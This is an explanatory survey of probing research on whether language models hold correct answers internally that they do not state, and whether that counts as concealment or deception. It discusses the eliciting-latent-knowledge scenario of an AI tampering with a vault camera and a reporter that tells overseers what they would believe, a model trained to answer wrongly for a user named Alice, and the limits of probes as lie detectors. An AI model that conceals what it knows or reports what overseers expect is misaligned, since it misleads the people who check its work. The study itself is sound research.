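# Whether correct answers that can be read inside a language model, but that it does not state, show concealment

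## What is found, and what would make it concealment

A language model can answer a question wrongly while its internal calculations hold enough information for a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick the right answer. Since about 2022, researchers have reported this mismatch between probes and stated answers in a range of models and on many kinds of question. Some interpret it as a sign that the model is concealing the right answer, while others think it has more ordinary causes.

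*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reports a model that gave "yes" a high probability when asked "Is Sting a police officer?", while a probe on its internal states scored "no" as the likelier answer. Sting is a singer whose old band was called the Police, so we can easily imagine a program that learned from text making this mistake without hiding anything, but that isn't evidence that it happened here. Judging whether the case shows concealment first requires knowing what the model's output probability and the probe's score each measure.

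### From text to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the design with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network updates each token's vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so anything that affects the next word must reach the last token's vector at the last layer.

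From that final vector the model computes one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. "Louisiana" should get a high one here and "banana" a low one. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

The program picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Oliver points out in *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* that adding the same constant to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so only differences between logits matter. For a yes-or-no question, the relevant difference is the logit margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". A margin of 2 makes "yes" about 7.4 times as probable as "no".

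### How a probe works, and what AUROC measures

A probe takes a hidden state h and returns a probability. The usual kind is logistic regression:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, so that p is high for examples people have labelled correct and low for those labelled incorrect. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

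*LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, uses a typical probing method. The researchers pair each question once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one, taken from the model's own wrong outputs where there are any. They run each question and answer through the model, save the hidden state of the last token at every layer, and train a separate probe for each layer. They choose a layer using a development set and report its score on a test set. The test set matters because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training examples by accident, so an answer counts as decodable only if the probe identifies it in examples it was not trained on.

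Liu and colleagues use much the same method, on the last layer. They query the model with the question alone, but when they probe it, they give it the question followed by a candidate answer, and the probe classifies the pair. So the "yes" and the "no" about Sting come from separate runs on different texts.

Many papers score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. If three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all six would leave it at 0.89, but a cut-off of 0.5 would then reject every answer. Because a probe can rank answers well and still misclassify many of them, its AUROC is not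 directly comparable with a model's plain accuracy.

### Four claims that often run together

Discussions of the mismatch tend to start from the finding that an answer can be decoded from the model and go on to make three stronger claims: that the answer is in a form the model could put into words, that the model uses it in computing its output, and that the model withholds it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

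Whether an answer can be decoded depends on both the model's hidden states and the classifier trained to read them. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, sets a stricter standard than most papers for saying that a model "encodes" an answer. A linear readout must recover the answer that the evidence supports, and the same readout must flip when the question is minimally changed so that the opposite answer is correct. Control readouts of the same shape, including one along a random direction, must do no better than chance. Even when these conditions are met, the paper claims only a gap between hidden state and output, and states that it is not claiming human-style understanding.

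An answer can meet that standard even if the model cannot state it. The model produces words through a fixed map from its final vector to logits, and a trained probe may pick up patterns that this map ignores. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compares the two by reading the hidden states through both the output map and a probe. The hardest items use sentences like "Mary promised Tom to leave", where the reader has to work out that Mary is the one leaving. On these items, in a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe scored 1.000, while the output map and the model's behaviour both scored 0.792. So on about a fifth of the items, the probe picked up information that the output map did not turn into a correct answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found a related split when it tested whether models recognise that a mathematics problem has a solution. Probes could decode both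 what the model represented internally and what it would say, but along separate directions.

Neither result proves that the model could not have stated the answer under another prompt. The same caution applies to *Structured but Silent* (2026), in which the model had to label the abilities a user's query calls for. For 29.6% of queries, the probe got every label right and the model's stated classification did not, while the reverse was true for 3.6%. The researchers showed the model four worked examples before asking, and they limit the finding to the prompts they tried.

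A model may also fail to use an answer that it could state. Suppose it names a novel's author correctly when asked outright, yet says "yes" when asked whether a different writer wrote it. If an experimenter overwrites the trace of the true author during the second question and the "yes" stays just as strong, the model could state the answer but didn't use it there. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) suggests that something like this may happen. On trials that the model got wrong, a probe on the last layer still found the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, and the paper describes the information as "present but not used". The probe result supports the claim that the information was present, but testing whether it was used requires changing the hidden state and seeing whether the answer changes. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own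 probes.

A model can also use information that it cannot state. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, argues that only part of what a model represents is available for verbal report, as in people. The rest can still shape the output. So these claims cannot be ordered so that each one implies those below it.

Finally, a model can use the right answer in its calculation and still give the wrong one without withholding anything. Ruscio (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, compares the support for the correct first token of an answer with the support for its strongest rival. In most of the models, raising the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers made it the top token in the majority of failures. In those cases, the right answer contributed to the calculation but had less support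 than its rival. The correct answer came even closer to being stated in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), where the yes-no logit margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones at 0.887 without a probe, but the stated verdicts were unreliable because the cut-off between yes and no was badly placed.

### What concealment would require

On a workable definition, a model conceals an answer when it has the answer in a form it could state, but gives another answer, or none, through a process that responds to its having that answer. For example, a model that conceals the capital of France avoids "Paris" because that is its internal answer. If its internal answer had been "Lyon", it would have avoided "Lyon". A model that merely falls for a tempting wrong answer is not concealing anything, even if it has the right answer internally, because it does not give the wrong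 answer in response to having the right one.

One borderline case for the definition is a mechanism Oliver lists among those that can keep an internal answer out of the output: a component that lowers the score of any token that has already appeared in the text. Such a component can suppress a correct answer, but it seems wrong to call this concealment, since it would treat the token the same way if it were not the answer to anything. Testing different wordings of the answer would help show whether the suppression applies to the answer itself or only to a particular word.

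The definition of concealment does not require a motive. Deception also requires that the concealment or false statement serve to produce a false belief in somebody. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape, and an opossum that plays dead deceives by a conditioned or instinctive response. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will do to an opponent's beliefs, and they want a detector to catch only this tactical kind of deception. One of their examples is a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. They think it is probably carrying out a trained response rather than trying to influence Alice's beliefs. It would still be concealing the right answer if it worked that answer out and then steered away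 from it, but not if the name simply triggered wrong answers without the model working out the right one.

Liu and colleagues use "deception" far more loosely, for every case where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They put the word in quotation marks, say they are not claiming communicative intent, and keep the label only to match earlier papers. The online essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* defines deception as knowingly giving people false or misleading information, which is closer to ordinary usage. Its author is unsure whether a flattering chatbot qualifies, because the chatbot may not register that the flattery is false.

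### Published standards for belief and honesty

"Knowingly" implies belief, and there is no agreed test for belief in a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for belief, each of which an internal representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The Sting probe is a convenient case to test them on.

- **Accuracy**: what the probe decodes should be mostly true on subjects where anyone would expect the model to be well informed. Being right about one singer counts for very little.
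- **Coherence**: a probe that rejects "Sting is a police officer" should accept "Sting is not a police officer", and should give the same verdict when the wording changes and the meaning does not.
- **Uniformity**: the same way of decoding should work for singers, cities and sums.
- **Use**: the model should draw on the representation, in the role that a belief would play, when it computes its output. One check is to alter the representation and see whether performance suffers.

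*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it states only what it believes, truthful if it states only what is true, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Evans and colleagues do not settle how to ascribe beliefs to a system, but they expect a good method to identify states that predict the system's competent behaviour and correspond naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. This expectation is close to Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

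Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, studied only models' responses, not their internals. They gave a range of models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases, in three settings that included screening patients for kidney disease and playing the party game Werewolf. They tested whether a single number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict responses they had set aside. For the most capable models, it ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, but it did much worse for weaker models. This approach treats a belief as whatever best explains the whole pattern of responses.

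These standards lead to different conclusions about Sting. If the model answers "yes" under every framing, Smolin and Wilder's method would assign it the belief that he is a police officer, whatever the probe showed. Herrmann and Levinstein would not treat the probe's reading as a belief until someone had tested the probe for coherence, uniformity and use. If it failed, there would be no belief for the "yes" to contradict, so the answer would not be dishonest in Evans and colleagues' sense, though it would still be untruthful.

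Such a statement might even be negligent, which Evans and colleagues define as unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. They prefer to enforce this standard because it avoids the question of what the system believes. A working probe looks like some evidence that recognition was feasible, though they do not make that argument. The same probe result could therefore bear on negligence without bearing on concealment.

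A model that has the answer but declines to reply is still honest by Evans and colleagues' definition, because it asserts nothing. It can still be concealing the answer if it declines because of what the answer is. Their account also allows for a failure that comparing a model's beliefs with its statements would not detect. If training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, a model can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood.

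### Where the worry came from

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, is the source of much of the present concern. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and the AI carries out whichever actions lead to footage that people like. Some of those actions may tamper with the camera, so that the footage still shows the diamond after it is gone.

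The paper says that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering, since otherwise it could not have forecast the footage so well. This argument differs from the one about Sting because it assumes that the predictor uses its knowledge to make the forecast. A model may not use an answer that a probe finds in it.

To extract this knowledge, the developers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it carries over to hard ones. Two different reporters would do equally well in that training, because they give the same answers in simple cases. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.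 When the tampering is too clever for people to spot, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If the human labels contain mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it copies them.

The human simulator is a hard case for any definition of concealment. It derives its answer from the footage and the actions, so when scenes look the same to a person, it would say "yes" whether or not the diamond was there. Its answer does not depend on the knowledge held elsewhere in the system, so by the definition above it conceals nothing. Evans and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a company spokesperson sincerely says something her colleagues know to be false. They allow that the company may have lied even if she has not.

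Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, count a simulator, which reports the evaluator's best guess, as dishonest. They define an honest answer as the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what it observes. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions is a simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a simulator remains a possible outcome of any method that does not favour some equally capable agents over others. The second theorem does not establish how likely that outcome is, and both theorems assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. The theorems show why feedback on answers, however accurate, cannot guarantee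 an honest system. A method that also examines the agent's internals could select among equally capable agents, so the proof does not cover it. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide feedback based on the internals.

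## How the gap between probes and outputs is measured, and how large it is

People most often cite two studies, by overlapping groups of researchers, as evidence that a model's internals hold information that its outputs lack. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to tell whether a model's answer was right, then used them to choose among several answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined a measure of hidden knowledge and used it to estimate how much three models have. Both studies found a gap between probes and outputs, but its size depends a good deal on which output score the probe is compared with.

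### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without the extra training that makes a model follow instructions. The models wrote free-text answers to questions from ten datasets, and the researchers labelled each answer right or wrong. They then used a probe to predict the label from the model's hidden states.

Earlier studies mostly read the hidden state at the last token of the question or answer. But if a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", the last token belongs to a remark about the city, and only "Hartford" makes the answer right. Orgad and colleagues defined the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, and they used a language model to find them. Probes worked best when they read the hidden state at these tokens.

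The competing scores were computed from the model's outputs. Some were the mean or minimum of the logits over the response's tokens. Another, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-trained models. For the output-based scores, it shows the best of the six in the main comparison. WinoBias tests whether gender stereotypes affect which person a model takes a pronoun to refer to.

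| Model | Questions | Best output-based score | Probe at last token | Probe at exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Trivia | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B | Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Trivia | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B | WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

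The probe beats the best output-based score by 0.04 to 0.33 when applied at the exact answer, but scores lower than it in two of the six cases when applied at the last token. Output-based scores also improve when they are computed over the right tokens. On Mistral's mathematics answers, the minimum logit scored 0.51 over the whole response and 0.71 over the exact answer alone, so using the whole-response score as the baseline would have made the gap look much bigger.

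A probe can get a high AUROC here even when the model doesn't have the right answer, because these scores compare answers to different questions. The probe can do well by detecting which questions the model tends to get wrong. A probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, still scored 0.76 on Mistral's trivia answers. Orgad and colleagues suggest that this hidden state reflects the model's general ability to answer the question.

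The probes also transferred badly between kinds of task. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. They scored it by its AUROC or one minus its AUROC, whichever was larger, in case the ranking came out reversed. This score can't fall below 0.5, so values somewhat above that are weak evidence of transfer. The transferred probes generally did little better than the researchers' best logit-based score. The exceptions were mostly among tasks that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. The researchers conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

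That conclusion weakens one simple account of concealment, in which a model keeps a single internal record of what is true and overrides it when it answers. It is also evidence that these probes fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. But the probes might have failed to transfer because each one learned features specific to its own dataset.

### Choosing among a model's own answers

Comparing answers to the same question prevents a probe from scoring well by detecting which questions are hard. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1, which draws each token with the probability the model assigns it. They selected the answer that the probe rated most likely to be correct, and compared it with a random choice, the most frequent answer, and the answer from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

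They also grouped the trivia questions by how the 30 answers were distributed. The model counted as consistently incorrect on a question if it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. For some of these questions the right answer never appeared, and for others it appeared at least once. In other groups, the model gave a right and a wrong answer at similar rates, or gave more than ten different answers.

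Using a probe to choose among the instruction-trained Mistral model's answers raised accuracy overall on trivia, WinoBias and mathematics. It added very little on trivia questions that the model mostly got right. The gains were large on questions where the model mostly gave one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one, where it gave competing answers, and where it gave many different answers. Orgad and colleagues put these gains at 30 to 40 percentage points "in some cases". They describe the many-answers group as the one in which no correct answer ever appeared, but this is presumably a slip, because no method of choosing could have helped there.

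The grouping itself produces part of this pattern. When a model is mostly right, there is little room to improve, and when one wrong answer makes up more than half the samples, picking the most frequent answer must fail. But when the probe succeeded in the second kind of case, it preferred a correct answer that the model rarely gave over a wrong one that it gave repeatedly, so it can't have been measuring only how often the model produces each answer.

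In these cases the model could state the right answer, because it did so at least once in 30 attempts. Its wrong answers aren't necessarily concealment, because a model that assigned more probability to the wrong answer would produce the same mixture of samples. The method provides no evidence about questions where all 30 answers were wrong.

Orgad and colleagues then trained probes to recognise the groups from the hidden states of the greedy answer. Across the four models, the probes' AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions with consistently incorrect answers. These results give little sign of a special process behind the consistent errors, but the probes could have missed one because the researchers trained them to sort questions by the spread of answers, not to detect suppression.

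### Ranking every answer to the same question

Gekhman and colleagues think that judging answers one at a time is a poor test of knowledge, because a model can register that an answer is wrong without having the right one. They ask instead how well a scoring method ranks all the plausible answers to a question. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and compute:

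K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

K is essentially an AUROC computed within a single question, except that ties count as failures. A stricter measure, K*, equals 1 if the method ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average both measures over many questions. Knowledge is external if the method scores answers using only the model's token probabilities, and internal if it uses the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge when its internal K is higher than its external K.

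They tried three external scores:

- **P(a|q)** is the probability that the model would generate answer a to question q. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it.
- **P_norm(a|q)** raises that product to the power 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, so that an answer doesn't score badly just for being long.
- **P(True)** is again the model's own verdict on a proposed answer, here the probability of replying "A" for correct when only "A" and "B" count.

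The internal score is a linear probe's estimate of whether the answer is correct, based on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the answer.

One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. For Gemma 2 9B, the set of answers contained two correct and four incorrect answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

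| Answer | P(a\|q) | P_norm(a\|q) | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

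Under P(a|q), "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correctly ordered pairs, while "Volvo Buses" ranks last and gives none. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so one fewer pair is ordered correctly. Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" ranks above two. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K and K* are both 1.

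The probe's scores are less impressive than its ranking. The best answer gets 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would reject all six, and "Volvo" is ahead of "BMW Group" by only 0.015. A random ranking would also get K = 1 on this question one time in 15. This example shows how the measure works, but the evidence for hidden knowledge has to come from the averages across questions.

For those averages, Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions per model, asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which label represents a musician or which company makes a product. They chose these types of question because the answers are hard to guess and fairly unambiguous. The models were instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the reference answer if it was missing. Another language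 model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its grades by hand and estimated its accuracy at above 99%, but a single wrong grade can still flip K*.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions for which the model's greedy answer was correct, so the model probably knew the answers to nearly all of them. The greedy answer was the positive example for each question. To get a negative example, they sampled at temperature 2 until the model gave a wrong answer. This was meant to teach the probe to distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question, and not just to recognise questions that the model knows.

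They also checked whether the probe could have picked up useful facts from its training set. Classifiers given only the words, or the average of the model's input vectors for them, scored between 49.1% and 50.9% on balanced test pairs, which is no better than guessing. A probe on the hidden states scored 64.0%, so the hidden states contribute something, but the probe is far from a reliable measure of what the model knows.

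### The size of the gap

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on four subjects, giving 12 comparisons. In all 12, the probe's average K was higher than that of any external score, by a statistically significant margin. The gap, as a percentage of the external score, averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For example, if the best external K were 0.50 and the probe's were 0.70, the gap would be 40%, but the probe would have ranked 20 more pairs in every hundred correctly.

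Llama's gap is small mainly because P(True) worked well on it. P(True) was the best external score in every comparison, and against the other two the probe's lead over Llama's outputs would have been considerably larger. In other words, just asking the model about each answer brought out a good part of what would otherwise have counted as hidden. A better question might bring out more. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking for numerical ratings, which worked poorly, and they did not specially optimise the prompt that produced the answers. Elsewhere, a plain logit margin has come close to doing a probe's job, as in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*

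The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 2,000 labelled questions while the external scores learned from none. Gekhman and colleagues reply, in effect, that they only want to show that hidden knowledge exists, and one successful internal score is enough for that. This is fair for the internal side, since a better probe could only raise internal K. But a better external score would raise external K, so the 40% gap, measured between one probe and the best of three output scores, is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the true gap.

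The practical gains were much smaller than 40%. Greedy decoding averaged 21.2% accuracy. Choosing one answer from the 1,000 samples averaged 22.3% when the researchers took the answer with the highest P(a|q), and 23.7% when they used the probe. Picking a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have given 44.3%, so for many questions the model had produced a correct answer that the probe did not pick. The comparison does not include P(True), the strongest external score on K.

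K and success at picking can diverge because K depends on how highly a method ranks every wording of the right answer, while picking depends only on which answer it ranks first. Suppose there are two correct answers and three wrong ones. A method that ranks one correct answer first and the other last picks correctly, with K = 3/6. If it instead ranks a wrong answer first and both correct ones next, it picks wrongly, but K rises to 4/6.

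### Correct answers that never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues counted the questions that the model practically never answered correctly, even though the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. For each of these questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01. These were 9% of questions on average in the latest version of the paper and 7.2% in an earlier version.

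The researchers inserted these answers, so the probe might have detected that they were not the model's own. Its training makes the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. The positive examples were the model's preferred answers and the negative ones came from high-temperature sampling, so a probe that had merely learned to favour probable text would have given the inserted answers lower scores.

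A perfect chooser would have reached 44.3%, so about 56% of questions had no correct answer among the samples. Under the paper's conditions, the probe ranked the reference answer first on only roughly one in six of those, or 9% of all questions. For most of the others, the experiment gives no evidence that the model had the answer.

Even on the 9%, the probe judges an answer that someone has supplied. The model's hidden state after it reads the question followed by "Volvo Buses" differs detectably from its state after "BMW". This doesn't show that the model represented "Volvo Buses" anywhere before the researchers supplied it. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, for people as well, and Gekhman and colleagues compare the phenomenon to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. To conceal an answer, the model would need to have it in a form it could state without help. A thousand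 failed attempts are, if anything, evidence against that, at least under the prompt the researchers used.

Both teams offer explanations for the gap that don't involve concealment. Orgad and colleagues suggest that because models learn to predict likely tokens, mechanisms that favour likely text may override those that favour the truth. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that later stages of training may concentrate probability on one answer, or reward fluent style over accuracy. Neither team tested its explanation, and neither tested for a motive or for a process that steers the model away from an answer because it is correct.

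### Larger models and rarer facts

Gekhman and colleagues limited their main study to models of seven to nine billion parameters because of cost. They also ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion, and again found evidence of hidden knowledge.

*LUMOS* tested a different family, OLMo 2, whose training data are public, so the researchers could count how often each person, place or thing appeared in the corpus. For facts about things that appeared exactly once, a probe scored 84%, while the models' own answers were correct 54% of the time. This looks like the same phenomenon, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the model had to choose among several options and the probe's task is easier to get right by guessing.

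The gap also narrowed as the models grew. On questions drawn from web text in the training data, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 70.1% correctly and its probe scored 83.3%. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 80.2% correctly and its probe scored 78.3%. When the prompt included five worked examples, the larger model scored 79.9% and its probe 85.3%. Because the probe's lead depends on the prompt, it is hard to interpret as a fixed body of knowledge that the model conceals.

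*LUMOS* also included questions about events after the training data ended, which the models could not have learned. Without worked examples, the 32-billion-parameter model's probe scored about 51% on both sets of these questions, close to chance. This suggests the probe's success on older material came largely from what the model had learned in training, not from clues in the wording of the answers. With five worked examples, though, the probe reached 70.3% on one of the two sets, which knowledge from training can't easily explain.

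## Whether a probe reads truth or something that coincides with it

A probe trained to detect truth can do just as well on its training data by using any other feature of the hidden states that matches the labels. This may be why Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred badly between datasets.

Suppose a probe is trained only on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", some with the right country and some with a wrong one. A language model usually assigns higher probability to the true sentences. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of such sentences and the log probability that Llama 2 70B assigned them. A probe that read only how probable the text was would therefore do well on these sentences. It would do worse than guessing on sentences containing "not", where the correlation was −0.63. This is because a sentence like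 "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but ends with the country to which the model assigns the highest probability.

A held-out test set from the same dataset can't show whether a probe reads truth or something that coincides with it, because the two coincide there too. Some features are much harder to separate from truth than probability is, such as what most people believe, what a character in the prompt believes, or what answer the task calls for. A probe could be reading any of these, and any of them could disagree with the model's output without the model having withheld anything.

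### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on human labels may learn to predict what people think rather than what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that uses no labels. It relies on true answers being logically consistent. If "yes" has a 90% chance of being the right answer, "no" must have a 10% chance. The researchers expected few other features of a model to behave this way.

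The method has five steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x+, and "Are cats mammals? No" is x−.
2. Run both texts through the model and save a hidden state for each.
3. Normalise the hidden states. The most obvious difference between the two sets is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Subtracting the average x+ state from every x+ state, and the average x− state from every x− state, removes most of that difference.
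4. Train a linear probe p on the normalised states to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs.
5. To answer a question, take the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), and check whether it is above or below 0.5.

loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalizes the probe unless the smaller probability is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

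The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "yes". Burns and colleagues describe a way to choose the side without labels, but in their evaluations they tried both assignments and kept the one with the higher accuracy.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five of the models and excluding the sixth, which had trained on most of the datasets. The models' own outputs were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally frequent. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%.

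The result most relevant to concealment came from misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the mistakes even if it encoded the correct answer internally. In a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the adjusted outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. People found this exciting because CCS looks like a probe that still reads the truth when the output is wrong.

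CCS's robustness to a misleading prefix is limited evidence that the probe reads truth. The online essay *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* points out that the prefix significantly lowered answer accuracy in only one of the six models, so the other five barely tested this robustness. Burns and colleagues note that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, which suggests that accuracy fell because the prompt was unusual, not because the model was imitating errors. CCS was also robust only when the probe was placed in the part of UnifiedQA that reads the text. In the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

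### Why the loss cannot single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss suits any yes-or-no feature of the questions just as well as truth. Take a feature with no connection to truth, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now imagine a probe that gives x+ a score of h and x− a score of 1 − h. Its loss is:

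[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

This probe sorts questions by their number of letters, and its answer to every question is h. Its loss is zero, the lowest any probe can reach.

Real probes output values between 0 and 1, so a second theorem extends the argument to them. Suppose a probe gives the two statements 0.9 and 0.2, which amounts to answering "yes". Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which amounts to "no". Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence term that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, and with it both versions have a loss of 0.02. Flipping the scores on selected questions can turn any probe into one that has the same loss and gives any chosen set of answers.

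The theorems show that such probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean training would find one, or that a linear probe could express it. But the theorems do show that logic alone doesn't guarantee that CCS finds truth. If it does find truth, that must be because truth happens to be prominent in the hidden states, and whether it is prominent is an empirical question.

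### Planted words and borrowed opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice when the prompts contain another feature it could detect. They took movie reviews that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, had to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Both statements in a pair got the same word. They then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

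Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes sorted the prompts by the planted word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods that don't use logic, also found the planted word. Plots of the hidden states still showed some grouping by sentiment, but the grouping by planted word was more prominent.

The next experiment replaced "Banana" and "Shed" with a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected, and the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a clear effect.

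In a third version, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and so gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. It never stated her opinion of the text in question. On company texts, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give. Those probes did well on the other topics, so they were not simply inaccurate overall. The effect was less general than the previous ones. The other unsupervised methods still scored well on company texts, and Flan-T5 did not show the effect.

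If someone used one of those probes as a lie detector, and the model answered "company" where the probe gave a different answer, the detector would wrongly indicate that the model was contradicting its own knowledge, when it was only contradicting Alice.

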